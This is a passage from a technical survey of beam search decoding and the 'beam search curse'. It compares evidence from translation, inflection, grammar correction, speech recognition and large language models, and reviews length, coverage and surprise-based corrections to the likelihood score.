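If the mode is unreliable because probability is spread over many good translations, the curse should disappear in tasks with only one right answer. Word inflection is close to such a task. For example, the only correct genitive plural of the German word "Bruder" is "Brüder".

Forster and colleagues tested inflection in 90 languages. Their Transformer inflected 90.34% of words correctly with greedy search and 90.37% with both a beam of 10 and exact search. Greedy search found the mode for more than 99% of words. For comparison, they also tested a German-to-English translation model, where greedy search missed the mode for 63.1% of sentences.

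The inflection model seems to give the empty output more than a negligible probability. Its average log-probability was −6.56, or about 1 in 700 if the logarithms are natural. That is roughly ten times the typical value in Shi and colleagues' unsmoothed German-to-English model. The crucial difference was the probability of the best alternative. In the inflection model, the most probable inflection typically had a probability of about 54%, so the empty output was never the most probable output.

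But even on an unambiguous task, the mode can be empty if the model has too little training data. Forster and colleagues also tested a hidden Markov model, an older kind of model, which they combined with neural networks. For Zarma, a language with only 56 training examples, this model's mode was empty for 81.25% of the test words. They conclude that either ambiguity or a shortage of training data could explain the failures in translation, and that they cannot tell which from their results.

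Stahlberg and colleagues compared translation with grammar correction, using Transformers of the same size without label smoothing. To measure how uncertain each task is, they collected several human answers to the same input and calculated

u = average edit distance between two answers / average length of an answer

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other. "He went home" and "he walked home" are each three words long and differ by one word substitution, so u is 0.33. Values of u were clearly higher for translation than for grammar correction, even for sentences of similar length.

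Beam width affected the two tasks differently, as predicted. Translation quality peaked at a width of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction improved up to a width of about 10 and then stayed level. In grammar correction, beams wider than 10 always found the mode, so exact search gave the same results.

These tasks differ in more than ambiguity. A corrected sentence is usually almost the same as its source, so the input largely determines the length, and copying the source does little harm. This makes two of the errors that ruin translations at wide beams much less of a danger. Stahlberg and colleagues partly address this difference by comparing sentences within each task. Among translations of similar length, sentences with more varied human translations had more search errors. Probability was also spread more widely across their possible outputs, with a correlation of −0.53 between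 u and the total probability of the 100 best outputs. This links ambiguity to the shape of the distribution, but it does not directly show that ambiguous sentences lose more quality.

The beam search curse can occur even when a task has little ambiguity. In speech recognition, a recording usually has one correct transcript, but Provilkov and Malinin found that wider beams still increased the share of words that the system got wrong. Early endings affected only 0.9% of recordings but added 0.57 percentage points to the error rate, while all other deteriorations added 0.13. The overall harm was small and occurred mainly in transcripts longer than most of the training examples.

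Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, created a range of tasks, from translation to free text generation, that differ only in how far the input determines the output. Length bias became weaker the more the input determined the output. This contradicts an earlier explanation of why translation models produce overly short outputs while story generators repeat themselves. Researchers had attributed the contrast to how far the input determines the output, which implies that length bias should be strongest in translation.

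This agrees with the idea that a larger number of acceptable outputs makes the mode worse. Riley and Chiang also found that the problems affected the mode and not the distribution as a whole, which supports Eikema and Aziz. But total uncertainty cannot be the full explanation, because label smoothing also makes the distribution more uncertain and did not have the same effect. This is possibly because smoothing gives probability to every token, including wrong ones, whereas a freer task divides it among outputs that make sense.

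### Which explanations survive

The same kind of neural network handles inflection and grammar correction without the beam search curse, so neural networks are not inherently unsuited to generating language. Length bias remains a viable explanation for outputs that end too early, which can cause most of the damage in a system that uses plain likelihood. But it cannot explain why an English sentence scores higher than a German one of the same length.

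Faulty training data can also cause the curse, as adding copies to the data showed, but it is not always needed. Shi and colleagues' models returned empty outputs even though their training data contained none. The case for exposure bias as a cause is weaker because minimum risk training changes too much at once.

The previous section's explanation fits most of these results: a small error combines with a large number of good outputs that share the probability. It applies to blanks, copies, sentences in the wrong language and hallucinations, provided that their later tokens are easy to predict. In speech recognition, where few good outputs share the probability, the uncertainty that accumulates over a long transcript may have the same effect.

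A remedy for one of these errors may not help with the others. For instance, a rule against copying would have allowed the English sentence in the French-to-German example, because that sentence shares almost no words with the French source.

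## Search by likelihood in large language models

The beam search curse affects some uses of large language models but not others. Exact search still returns blank or useless text for many open-ended requests, and wider beams did not improve results on mathematics and science problems and often made them worse. In translation, where researchers first noticed the curse, one fine-tuned language model showed no sign of it. When an answer is only a few words long, a list of the most probable candidates is useful.

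The evidence is much more limited than for conventional translation systems, and some of it comes from models that are small and old by 2026 standards.

### Repetition in open-ended text

Likelihood search fails badly when a language model has to continue a story or an article. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that beam search makes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce degenerate text that often repeats the same phrases (cited in Yoshida et al.).

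Search by likelihood can favor repetitive text because, once a phrase has appeared several times, the model assigns a high probability to the next repetition. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.98 each have a combined probability of 0.36, while fifty tokens of more varied prose, at 0.5 each, have a combined probability of less than one in a quadrillion. Copied source sentences in translation have the same advantage. Length bias can't explain the repetition, because a repetitive text can be as long as a good one.

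Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that people's ratings of text generated by language models rose with the text's likelihood up to a point and then fell, which is a pattern of overoptimization. Quirks of BLEU can't explain this result because people rated the text themselves.

### Exact search on a seven-billion-parameter model

Yoshida and colleagues used Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to find the modes of language models. The largest model, Meta's LLaMA-7B from 2023, has seven billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the translation and story models they also tested. To run the search on a single graphics processor, they had to reduce the memory it used for stored results.

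They gave LLaMA 1,000 instructions from a public collection, each shorter than 256 tokens. They repeated the test with Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and chat. The story model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translation model | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | 28.7% |
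| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | 16% |
| Guanaco | 7.7% |

LLaMA-7B has the highest rate of blank modes in the table, but its result is the hardest to interpret. The model was not trained to follow instructions, so its training did less to make blank answers unlikely. Alpaca and Guanaco, whose modes were blank much less often, are a better guide to the assistants that people use.

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor fine-tuning seems to reduce the problem of degenerate modes. Their results do suggest that fine-tuning reduces blank modes, since Guanaco's mode was blank about a ninth as often as LLaMA's. But other useless outputs replaced some of the blanks. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output".

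Alpaca's placeholder probably comes from the model's fine-tuning data. If so, it is another rare fault with a single fixed wording, like the copies in translation data.

As the earlier explanations predict, whether the mode was blank varied with the type of request. When LLaMA's mode was not blank, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer. The instructions for which Alpaca and Guanaco had blank modes were generally much more open-ended. As in translation, blank modes were also more common when the reference answer was longer.

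These tests covered only English output, and Yoshida and colleagues lacked the resources to search the largest public models, so the 7.7% figure should not be applied to a current assistant. The more durable finding is that fine-tuning can make a model much more useful without making its single most probable answer reliable.

### Excluding the bad outputs

The translation model illustrates Yoshida and colleagues' view that a good mode often lies just below the bad one. One Chinese sentence used in their fixed-length search reported a bombing that killed four people at a Thai tourist site. The table shows the odds of the sentence's most probable translations, calculated from their log-probabilities.

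| Most probable translation | Length in tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | Not fixed | 1 in 2,700 |
| "Four people died" | 4 | 1 in 10,100 |
| "Four people were killed." | 6 | 1 in 17,500 |
| "In Thailand, four people died." | 8 | 1 in 31,900 |
| "A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people." | 10 | 1 in 41,400 |
| "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | 12 | 1 in 14,800 |

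The longest translation is also the most complete, and it is more probable than those of 6, 8 and 10 tokens. The blank translation is only about five times as probable as the longest one.

On a set of sentences with references of up to 20 tokens, the 12-token modes scored 5.8 BLEU and the unrestricted modes scored 0.5. The 12-token modes also scored higher on BLEURT, a neural metric, with 47.9 against 27.7. Their scores remained low partly because of the 12-token limit. Exact search at realistic lengths was too slow.

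For longer outputs, Yoshida and colleagues used beam search with a classifier. The classifier estimates how likely a partial output is to end up with a desired attribute a, such as a certain length. The program then ranks each partial output by

log P(partial output) + log P(a | partial output)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given the attribute equals the probability of the text times the probability of the attribute given the text, divided by the overall probability of the attribute. The program can ignore this divisor because it is the same for every candidate.

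They compared this method with a cruder one that bans the end token until the target length and then forces it. The crude method often cuts a sentence off in the middle, because nothing warns the program that the end is coming. With the target set to the length of the reference, the results for Chinese to English were:

| Method | Beam width | More probable output | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
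| With classifier | 5 | 62.5% | 17.3 | 63.9 |
| Forced length | 5 | 26.4% | 17.4 | 59.9 |
| With classifier | 20 | 50.3% | 17.8 | 64.9 |
| Forced length | 20 | 29.3% | 17.6 | 61.8 |

The third column gives the share of sentences for which each method found the more probable translation at the same width. The classifier did so more often, and its outputs scored three to four points higher on BLEURT. The methods' BLEU scores were nearly the same. Both methods improved slightly from width 5 to width 20. More thorough search was therefore compatible with better translations when the program was given the right length, although a real system would have to predict that length.

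A length requirement would not stop LLaMA from repeating its prompt, so Yoshida and colleagues trained another classifier on a reward model's predictions of human approval. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred beam search with the classifier 55.0% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. The classifier helped even when ordinary beam search returned some text rather than a blank. In those cases, the version with the classifier got a higher reward score 59.9% of the time and a lower one 19% of the time.

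This experiment is weak evidence that a good mode ranks just below a few bad ones. In the classifier's training data, 82.4% of answers were labeled bad, so the classifier selected for general quality rather than only removing blanks and copies. Much of the improvement may have come from the reward model rather than from LLaMA's likelihood. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the result suggestive.

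### Translation with a language model

In *Salute the Classic* (2024), Pang, Ye and colleagues revisited the six challenges that Koehn and Knowles had listed in 2017, including beam search. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100,000 German-English sentence pairs and Alpaca's instruction data. They then used the seven-billion-parameter version to translate a 2023 test set of news and general text from German into English.

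As the beam widened, BLEU rose and COMET barely changed, whereas both scores could fall in older translation systems. Pang and colleagues suggest that the beam search challenge may not apply to language models.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment, which covers one model and one direction between two well-represented European languages. Some older systems also showed no decline until the beam was very wide, and He and colleagues' smaller model translated German to English equally well at widths 5 and 100. Translation quality that rises with beam width therefore rules out the curse only over the widths tested.

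The rise in BLEU may not mean that readers would find the translations better, either. In a separate test on Chinese literary texts, Pang and colleagues compared BLEU scores with the judgments of professional translators. Of the three systems tested, Google Translate had the highest BLEU score, 47.3, and the lowest human rating, while GPT-4 scored 43.7 and had by far the highest human rating. Three systems are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a higher BLEU score means a better translation.

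It is not clear why the decline did not appear. Fine-tuning on clean sentence pairs may have made blanks and copies too improbable for the search to select, or the model may have concentrated its probability on fewer translations. Exact search on the same model would help distinguish these explanations, but Pang and colleagues did not run it.

Results for one translation direction may also generalize poorly to others. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features* (2026) examines translation into 212 target languages, mainly with NLLB-200, a conventional multilingual translation model. The best beam width varied greatly between languages. Widening the beam found much more probable outputs for languages with certain grammatical and structural features, so the same increase in width can increase optimization by different amounts in different languages. The study also found that translation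 quality differed greatly between languages for Tower+, which is based on a language model.

Capable teams still use beam search for translation with language models. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT25 General Translation Shared Task*, used pure beam search in their entry for all 16 directions of an international translation competition. Their use of the method does not show that wider beams would have improved their translations.

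### Mathematics and science problems

Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, studied six reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with public parameters. They tested the models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

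Accuracy stayed level or fell as the beam widened. The reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B lost accuracy sharply at widths above 2, and the ordinary models declined similarly but less sharply. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, which can benefit from longer reasoning on hard problems, stayed flat or declined. Each problem has a definite correct answer, so these results do not depend on a crude measure of text quality.

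The table compares a beam of 8 with majority voting, which samples eight solutions at random and returns the most common final answer. It covers seven of the eight models because Agarwal and colleagues give no beam search score for DAPO-32B.

| Model | GPQA, beam search | GPQA, voting | AIME 2024, beam search | AIME 2024, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 72.2% | 74.2% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 59.6% | 64.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
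| QwQ-32B | 68.2% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.2% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.7% | 72.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 56.6% | 58.1% | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 70.7% | 33.3% | 83.3% |

Across all 28 comparisons, including those on the two 2025 AIME exams, voting did better in 24, beam search did better in two, and two were ties. Some differences are only one or two problems. Each 2025 exam has 15 problems, so one problem changes the score by 6.7 points.

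A more serious doubt is whether the experiment tested standard beam search. Agarwal and colleagues ran the models through the API of DeepInfra, a hosting company. Beam search needs the probabilities of many possible next tokens at every step, and they do not explain how they obtained these probabilities through the API. They also list temperature settings for all their experiments, although standard beam search involves no random sampling. The 50-point gap for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024 is large enough to make a fault in the setup a realistic possibility.

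If the implementation was sound, length bias is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. The beam search solutions averaged between 4,100 and 13,400 tokens across models, so most of them cannot have been blank. Shorter solutions were also not generally worse. R1 was one of the models that wider beams harmed most, yet its shorter solutions were correct more often than its longer ones, both on easier problems (95% versus 72%) and on harder ones (61% versus 48%).

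Another possible cause is that beam search looks for the most probable text, while the user only cares about the final answer. Suppose ten different solutions lead to the correct answer, each with a probability of 6%, and one flawed solution has a probability of 10%. The flawed solution is the mode, but the correct answer has a total probability of 60%. Majority voting usually finds the correct answer because it groups solutions by their final answer. This explanation, which Agarwal and colleagues did not test, applies the earlier argument about divided probability to reasoning.

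Voting also relies on the model's probabilities, since it picks the answer that appears most often in random samples. Its success suggests that the model's distribution has useful information that a search for the single most likely text can miss.

### Short answers

Beam search has a clearer advantage when the output is only a few words long. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate how confident a language model is in its answer to a question. The usual method draws several random answers and measures how closely they agree with the model's main answer. For answers of two to four tokens, 30% to 50% of the samples were duplicates, which wasted computation and made the estimates noisy.

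They replaced the samples with the distinct candidates from beam search and weighted each candidate by its probability. If sᵢ is the similarity between candidate i and the main answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty is

w₁ × (1 − s₁) + w₂ × (1 − s₂) + … + w_M × (1 − s_M)

Here M is the number of candidates, and each weight w is the candidate's probability divided by the total for all M.

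Suppose a model's main answer is "Paris", with a probability of 0.60. "Paris, France" has 0.25, "Lyon" has 0.05, and other cities share the remaining 0.10. The true probability of an answer that disagrees with "Paris" is therefore 0.15. Estimating it from the top three candidates gives 0.05 / 0.90, or about 0.06, which is too low by 0.09. An estimate from three random samples can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and its typical error is 0.21.

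Fadeeva and colleagues proved that the beam estimate has a smaller expected squared error whenever the candidates' total probability exceeds

1 − 1 / (2√M)

For ten candidates, this threshold is 84.2%. With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 22.7% of the questions in one trivia collection met the condition. Meeting it guarantees that the beam estimate is better, but the estimate can also be better below the threshold.

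The experiments covered six models and six collections of questions. The main measure rated how well the uncertainty scores identified bad answers, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. For one method of measuring disagreement, using beam candidates instead of random samples raised this rating from 0.505 to 0.543 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.630 to 0.650 with Gemma 3 4B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 with Qwen 3 8B. Across all 30 combinations of model and method, the average rating was at least as high with beam candidates as with random samples, although many of the gains were small.

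The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more. A list of the most probable outputs is informative when it covers most of what the model might write, which it usually doesn't do for longer texts.

In their principal tests, Fadeeva and colleagues generated the main answer with greedy search and used the beam only to judge it, so these experiments do not test whether a wider beam gives better answers.

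### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Most language model services can also favour probable text without searching for the mode. The usual control is the temperature, T, which changes each token's probability p to

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability to the most likely tokens. In the "Guten Morgen" model from the introduction, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first-token probability of "good" from 0.40 to 0.786, and lowers that of "hello" from 0.35 to 0.207 and that of the end token from 0.25 to 0.007, so the blank output almost never appears even though it is the mode of the original distribution.

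Sharpening the probabilities of whole outputs would have the opposite result. Raising each complete output's probability to the tenth power and rescaling would give the blank output about 73% and "good morning" about 17%. Low-temperature sampling is safer than its description suggests because it approaches greedy search as the temperature falls, and it never compares a finished blank output with a complete sentence.

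Top-p sampling offers similar protection. At each step, it keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and samples from that set. With p at 0.7, the program would keep "good" and "hello", which add up to 0.75, and discard the end token. With p at 0.95, it would keep all three. Cohen and Beck's rule against improbable tokens worked in much the same way, although they used it with beam search.

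In translation, sharpening loses little quality compared with beam search. With Pang and colleagues' Llama 2 system, sampling at a temperature of 0.1 scored 39.2 BLEU and 83.5 COMET, compared with 41.6 and 83.9 for a beam of 5. The COMET gap is small, though the BLEU gap of 2.4 points looks substantial. For the reasoning models, Agarwal and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, a much milder form of sharpening.

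*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes temperature sampling as one of the most common methods and greedy search as still widely used. It describes beam search as suitable for translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable, and less suitable for dialogue and stories. The results for reasoning suggest that this rule is incomplete, because a task can have one correct answer but many ways of reaching it.

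Slow inference is another reason to avoid wide beams. Pang and colleagues report an average inference time of 30 seconds for their language models and 0.3 seconds for conventional translation models. A wider beam increases this time, so developers have little reason to use beams wide enough to find out whether the curse persists.

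## Correcting the likelihood score

A narrow beam returns better translations than exact search, even though both rank outputs by the same score. Limiting the search must therefore add something the score lacks. Researchers have tried to add the missing part to the score, usually as a correction for length. If widening the beam then no longer makes translations worse, the correction has captured at least some of what the narrow beam supplied.

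In translation, length corrections can keep quality nearly level as the beam widens to a hundred or more hypotheses. But wide beams with a corrected score seldom produce much better translations than narrow ones, so the corrected score is still a weak guide to which full-length translation is best.

### Length and coverage

The simplest correction, length normalization, divides an output's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, counting the end token. In the "Guten Morgen" model from the introduction, this ranks "good morning" (−0.51) above the blank translation (−1.39). *Single-Queue Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) traces the method to a 2012 paper by Alex Graves, while *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* credits a 2014 translation system.

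Length normalization can't change the order of two outputs that are equally long, so it doesn't help when an English sentence outscores a German one of the same length, or when the model outputs a full-length copy of the source.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a more elaborate correction. Google's developers first divided by n, then by a power of n, and finally settled on

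score = S / ((5 + n) / 6)^α + β × (log min(a₁, 1) + log min(a₂, 1) + …)

The first part is a milder form of length normalization, and α sets its strength. The second is a coverage penalty with strength β. It uses the network's attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each source word when it produces a token. The weights for one output token add up to 1, and aᵢ is the total that source word i receives over the whole output. A source word with a total below 1 lowers the score.

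Google used 0.2 for both α and β. In the "Guten Morgen" model, with the length correction alone, the blank would still score higher than "Good morning", at −1.39 against −1.45. But the blank has only one token, so it has one unit of attention to divide between two source words. If it divides this evenly, the coverage penalty is 0.2 × (log 0.5 + log 0.5), or −0.28, and its score drops to −1.66. "Good morning" has three units of attention. If each source word receives at least one, there is no penalty, and "Good morning" scores higher because it stays at −1.45.

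The table gives BLEU scores for English to French at some of the settings that Google tested.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| β = 0.2 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| β = 1 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 27.2 |

The coverage penalty alone produces the whole gain, which suggests that likelihood gives too little weight to the content of the source and that short outputs are partly a symptom of this. That would fit the older phrase-based systems, which had to account for every source word. But Britz and colleagues found that a coverage penalty added nothing once the length penalty was large enough, so the two penalties may mostly correct the same problem.

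The correction can also make translations worse. With both terms at full strength, BLEU is three points lower than with no correction. The correction also helped less when Google had already refined the model with reinforcement learning, raising BLEU only from 32.0 to 32.2. Google attributes the smaller gain to such a model having already learned to translate the whole source.

### Rewards for each word

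Another correction, which researchers borrowed from statistical translation, adds a fixed reward γ for every token:

score = S + γ × n

In the "Guten Morgen" model, any reward above 0.073 puts "good morning" ahead of the blank. Murray and Chiang tune the reward by translating about 1,000 sentences, comparing the lengths with those of the references, and repeating the update

new γ = old γ + 0.2 × (reference length − output length)

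The procedure raises the reward when translations are too short and lowers it when they are too long. It doesn't measure translation quality, so any improvement in quality comes from getting the length right.

A reward without a limit can encourage rambling. At γ = 0.716, one of the values that Murray and Chiang arrived at, an extra token raises the score whenever its probability is above 0.49. Huang and colleagues therefore stop paying the reward at an expected length L:

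score = S + r × min(n, L)

For Chinese to English, they set L to 1.27 times the source length, the average ratio in their development data. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* replaces this fixed ratio with a small network that predicts the ratio for each source sentence. It also proposes two scores with no reward to tune. One of them, the adaptive reward, pays each token the average surprise, or negative log-probability, of the tokens in the beam at that step. The other, BP-Norm, is

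score = S / n + min(1 − L / n, 0)

If the predicted length for "Guten Morgen" is 3, the blank translation's score drops another 2 points to −3.39, while "good morning" stays at −0.51. The added term has the same form as BLEU's brevity penalty, so BLEU is a somewhat generous test of this method, and the paper has no human ratings.

*Tree-to-Sequence Attentional Neural Machine Translation* (2016), an earlier paper on English-to-Japanese translation, adds the log-probability of the output's length given the source's length to the likelihood score. It estimates this probability from sentence lengths in the training data. Length normalization had not helped in preliminary tests for this language pair.

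### Results at wider beams

Murray and Chiang compared plain likelihood, length normalization and a tuned word reward. The table gives BLEU scores for two of their systems.

| System and score | Width 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian–English, likelihood | 24.9 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 22.5 | – | 3.7 |
| Russian–English, normalized | 26.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | – | 25.3 |
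| Russian–English, word reward | 26.5 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 26.5 | – | 25.7 |
| French–English, likelihood | 30.0 | 28.9 | 25.4 | 21.9 | 19.4 | – |
| French–English, normalized | 30.7 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 30.7 | – |
| French–English, word reward | 29.4 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 29.8 | – |

Both corrections remove nearly all of the decline. Murray and Chiang conclude that the beam problem and the short-output problem are essentially the same. Results on short sentences, which leave little room for truncation, support this conclusion. On Russian sentences with references of up to 10 words, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 under plain likelihood lowered BLEU by less than 2 points, compared with more than 20 on the full test set.

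That conclusion is a little too strong. At width 1,000, the Russian–English translations produced with the reward were 2% longer than the references but still scored 0.8 points lower than at width 10, so something other than missing words must have caused that loss. Koehn and Knowles had also seen a decline despite normalization.

In the opposite direction, from English to French, the word reward helped less because the uncorrected translations at width 10 were already 3% longer than the references. The reward made them longer still and lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 25.5, although METEOR, another word-matching score, rose from 47.8 to 48.3.

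A reward tuned at one beam width may not work well at another. Murray and Chiang retuned the reward for each width, so they didn't test this directly. As the beam widened, the best reward fell from 0.716 to 0.562 for Russian to English but rose from 0.353 to 0.475 for English to French. At a width of 50, varying the reward between 0 and 1.2 changed BLEU by more than 5 points for German to English, so a badly chosen value can lower BLEU substantially.

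*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* provides a better test because it uses the same setting at two beam widths. The table shows BLEU scores for Chinese-to-English translation, measured against four references per sentence.

| Score | Width about 15 | Width about 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | 34.07 | 34.26 |
| Length normalization, safe stopping rule | 35.00 | 35.14 |
| Google penalties, α = β = 0.3 | 34.26 | 34.41 |
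| Bounded reward, fixed ratio | 35.76 | 35.98 |
| Bounded reward, predicted length | 35.81 | 36.13 |
| Adaptive reward | 35.75 | 36.23 |
| BP-Norm | 35.84 | 36.22 |

Every score rises slightly, so the settings carry over, at least between these two widths. The bounded rewards also do better than normalization, which still produced translations 11% to 12% too short. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, any reward from 1 to 1.5 gave a best score of 34.6 or 34.7, at widths between 15 and 20, so the exact value hardly mattered within that range. Without a reward, the best score was 32.2, at width 4.

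Settings seem to carry over less well between tasks. *OSU Multimodal Machine Translation System Report* (2017) uses the same bounded reward in a system that takes an image as well as text, and settles on a reward of 0.1 at beam width 5, compared with the 1.2 that Huang and colleagues had chosen.

### When to stop searching

A corrected score also needs a different stopping rule, because the score can rise as an output grows. Suppose a program searches the "Guten Morgen" model at width 3, ranks partial outputs by likelihood, and normalizes only the finished ones. After the second step, the blank output is at the top of the beam, so the program stops and returns it. If the program had continued for one more step, "good morning" would have finished with a better normalized score.

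*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* gives a safe rule for normalized scores. If R is the greatest length the program allows, it should stop only when

S of the top item / R ≤ best normalized score so far

If R is 6 in the example, the unfinished "good morning" has a log-likelihood of −1.43, which becomes −0.24 when divided by 6. This is higher than the blank's −1.39, so the search continues. Adding only the safe rule to length normalization raised BLEU by about 0.9. For the bounded reward, no output can receive a reward of more than r × L, so Huang and colleagues stop the search when the top item's S plus r × L is no higher than the best corrected score.

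A safe stopping rule can produce worse output when candidates are scored by plain likelihood. On Huang and colleagues' development data, their safe rule scored at most 32.2 BLEU, while OpenNMT's default rule, which can discard a finished output, scored 33.2. Adding a reward of 1.2 to the likelihood score raised the safe rule's result to 34.7, so the default rule's earlier advantage came from compensating for a fault in the score.

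Popular software libraries normally stop beam search once the number of finished outputs equals the beam width. Kasai and colleagues changed this stopping point directly by multiplying the required number of outputs by a "patience factor". With a beam width of 6 and a factor of 0.5, for example, the search stops after three finished outputs. They used a factor of 2 for translation and 0.5 for summarization.

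More patience improved translation slightly, raising the COMET score from English to Polish from 52.1 to 53.0. Summaries improved when patience was reduced, with ROUGE-L on the XSUM news dataset rising from 34.4 to 35.4. Kasai and colleagues suggest that stopping early suits summaries because they should be concise. If so, the stopping rule favored concise text in a way that the score did not.

### A penalty for surprising words

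Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, tried to state that kind of preference as a formula. They looked for a score whose exact maximum is the output that beam search returns. It has the form

score = log P(y | x) − λ × R(y)

where R is a penalty and λ is its weight. For greedy search, the penalty is

R(y) = (u₁ − m₁)² + (u₂ − m₂)² + … + (uₙ − mₙ)²

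Here u is the surprise of the chosen token and m is the surprise of the most probable token at the same position. Cohen and Beck used the difference between them to measure search discrepancies. Meister and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, exact search on this score returns the greedy output. A similar penalty reproduces search with a wider beam by comparing the set of outputs kept at each step with the most probable set of that size.

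In the "Guten Morgen" model, "good morning" has a penalty of 0 because each of its tokens is the most probable one. The blank has a gap of 0.47 and a penalty of 0.22. Exact search therefore returns the blank when λ is 0 and "good morning" when λ is above about 0.66.

Meister and colleagues use the penalty to support their view that text from narrow beams suits people's preference for evenly spread information. Cognitive scientists call the idea that people have this preference the uniform information density hypothesis. One of the paper's examples is "How big is the family that you cook for?" The word "that" is optional, but without it, "you" both marks the start of a new clause and begins its content.

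They tested the idea on German-to-English and English-to-French translation. As they increased the weight of the greedy penalty in exact search, BLEU approached the level of a good narrow beam, and surprise became more even across tokens. They then added penalties to ordinary beam search on 1,000 English-to-French sentences. With plain likelihood, BLEU fell from 36.42 at width 5 to 32.83 at width 100 and 14.66 at width 500. With every corrected score they compared, including length normalization, BLEU stayed above 35 at width 500. The weights did not change with the width, which is further evidence that one setting can work across a wide range of beam widths.

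Even with the penalties, wide beams did not do better than narrow ones. The highest score in the comparison was 36.92, from a penalized beam of width 5, and the best score at width 500 was 36.35.

### How many penalties would fit

The theorem supports the even-information account less than it may appear to, because many penalties could reproduce beam search's behavior and most of them have nothing to do with evenness. The greedy penalty is zero only when every token is the most probable one, so an unlimited weight on it rules out everything except the greedy output. Penalizing unsquared gaps, or counting the positions where an output departs from the greedy choice, would give the same result. For a wider beam, the penalty is defined by the sets that the beam would keep, so it comes close to restating the algorithm.

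The experiments are more informative because Meister and colleagues also tried penalties that measure evenness or surprise without reference to the greedy choice. The formulas give these values for the "Guten Morgen" model.

| Penalty | Blank | "Good morning" |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gaps from the most probable token | 0.22 | 0 |
| Variance of surprise | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average squared change from one token to the next | 1.92 | 0.39 |
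| Largest surprise | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Sum of squared surprise | 1.92 | 1.11 |

Variance is the most direct measure of evenness, but it favors the empty output, since a single token can't vary. In the experiments on real sentences, the variance penalty and the penalty on changes between neighboring tokens performed worst of the penalties tested. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because neither penalizes high surprise itself. Surprise can be perfectly even across an output when every token is equally improbable.

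These results fit a simpler description, in which a narrow beam avoids very surprising tokens and a good score should penalize them. Length normalization also prevented most of the collapse at width 500 without measuring evenness. The experiments therefore show that a formula can replace much of the narrow beam's effect, but they don't single out one formula as correct.

### Searching deeper instead of wider

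In 2023, Jinnai and colleagues tested a lookahead search that raised BLEU while making surprise less even, which is another reason to doubt the even-information account. They still think evenness matters, and propose that the best lookahead depth balances it against search errors.

Across the settings tested, beam width had a correlation of −0.92 with average output length, but lookahead depth had a correlation of only 0.12. A likely reason is that a short lookahead includes the probabilities of only a few more tokens in each unfinished output's score. In the two-word "Guten Morgen" example, looking one token ahead is enough to make greedy search return the blank, which has a probability of 0.25, against 0.24 for "good morning". In a 25-token sentence, two more tokens account for only a small part of the total drop in likelihood, so looking two tokens ahead does little to favor the blank.

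Looking further ahead helped less when Jinnai and colleagues moved from 100 sentences to complete test sets, where it was practical to look only one token ahead. At width 5, BLEU rose from 35.8 to 35.9 for English to French and from 29.3 to 29.4 for English to German. Some search errors are therefore probably harmful, but removing them this way improves BLEU very little.

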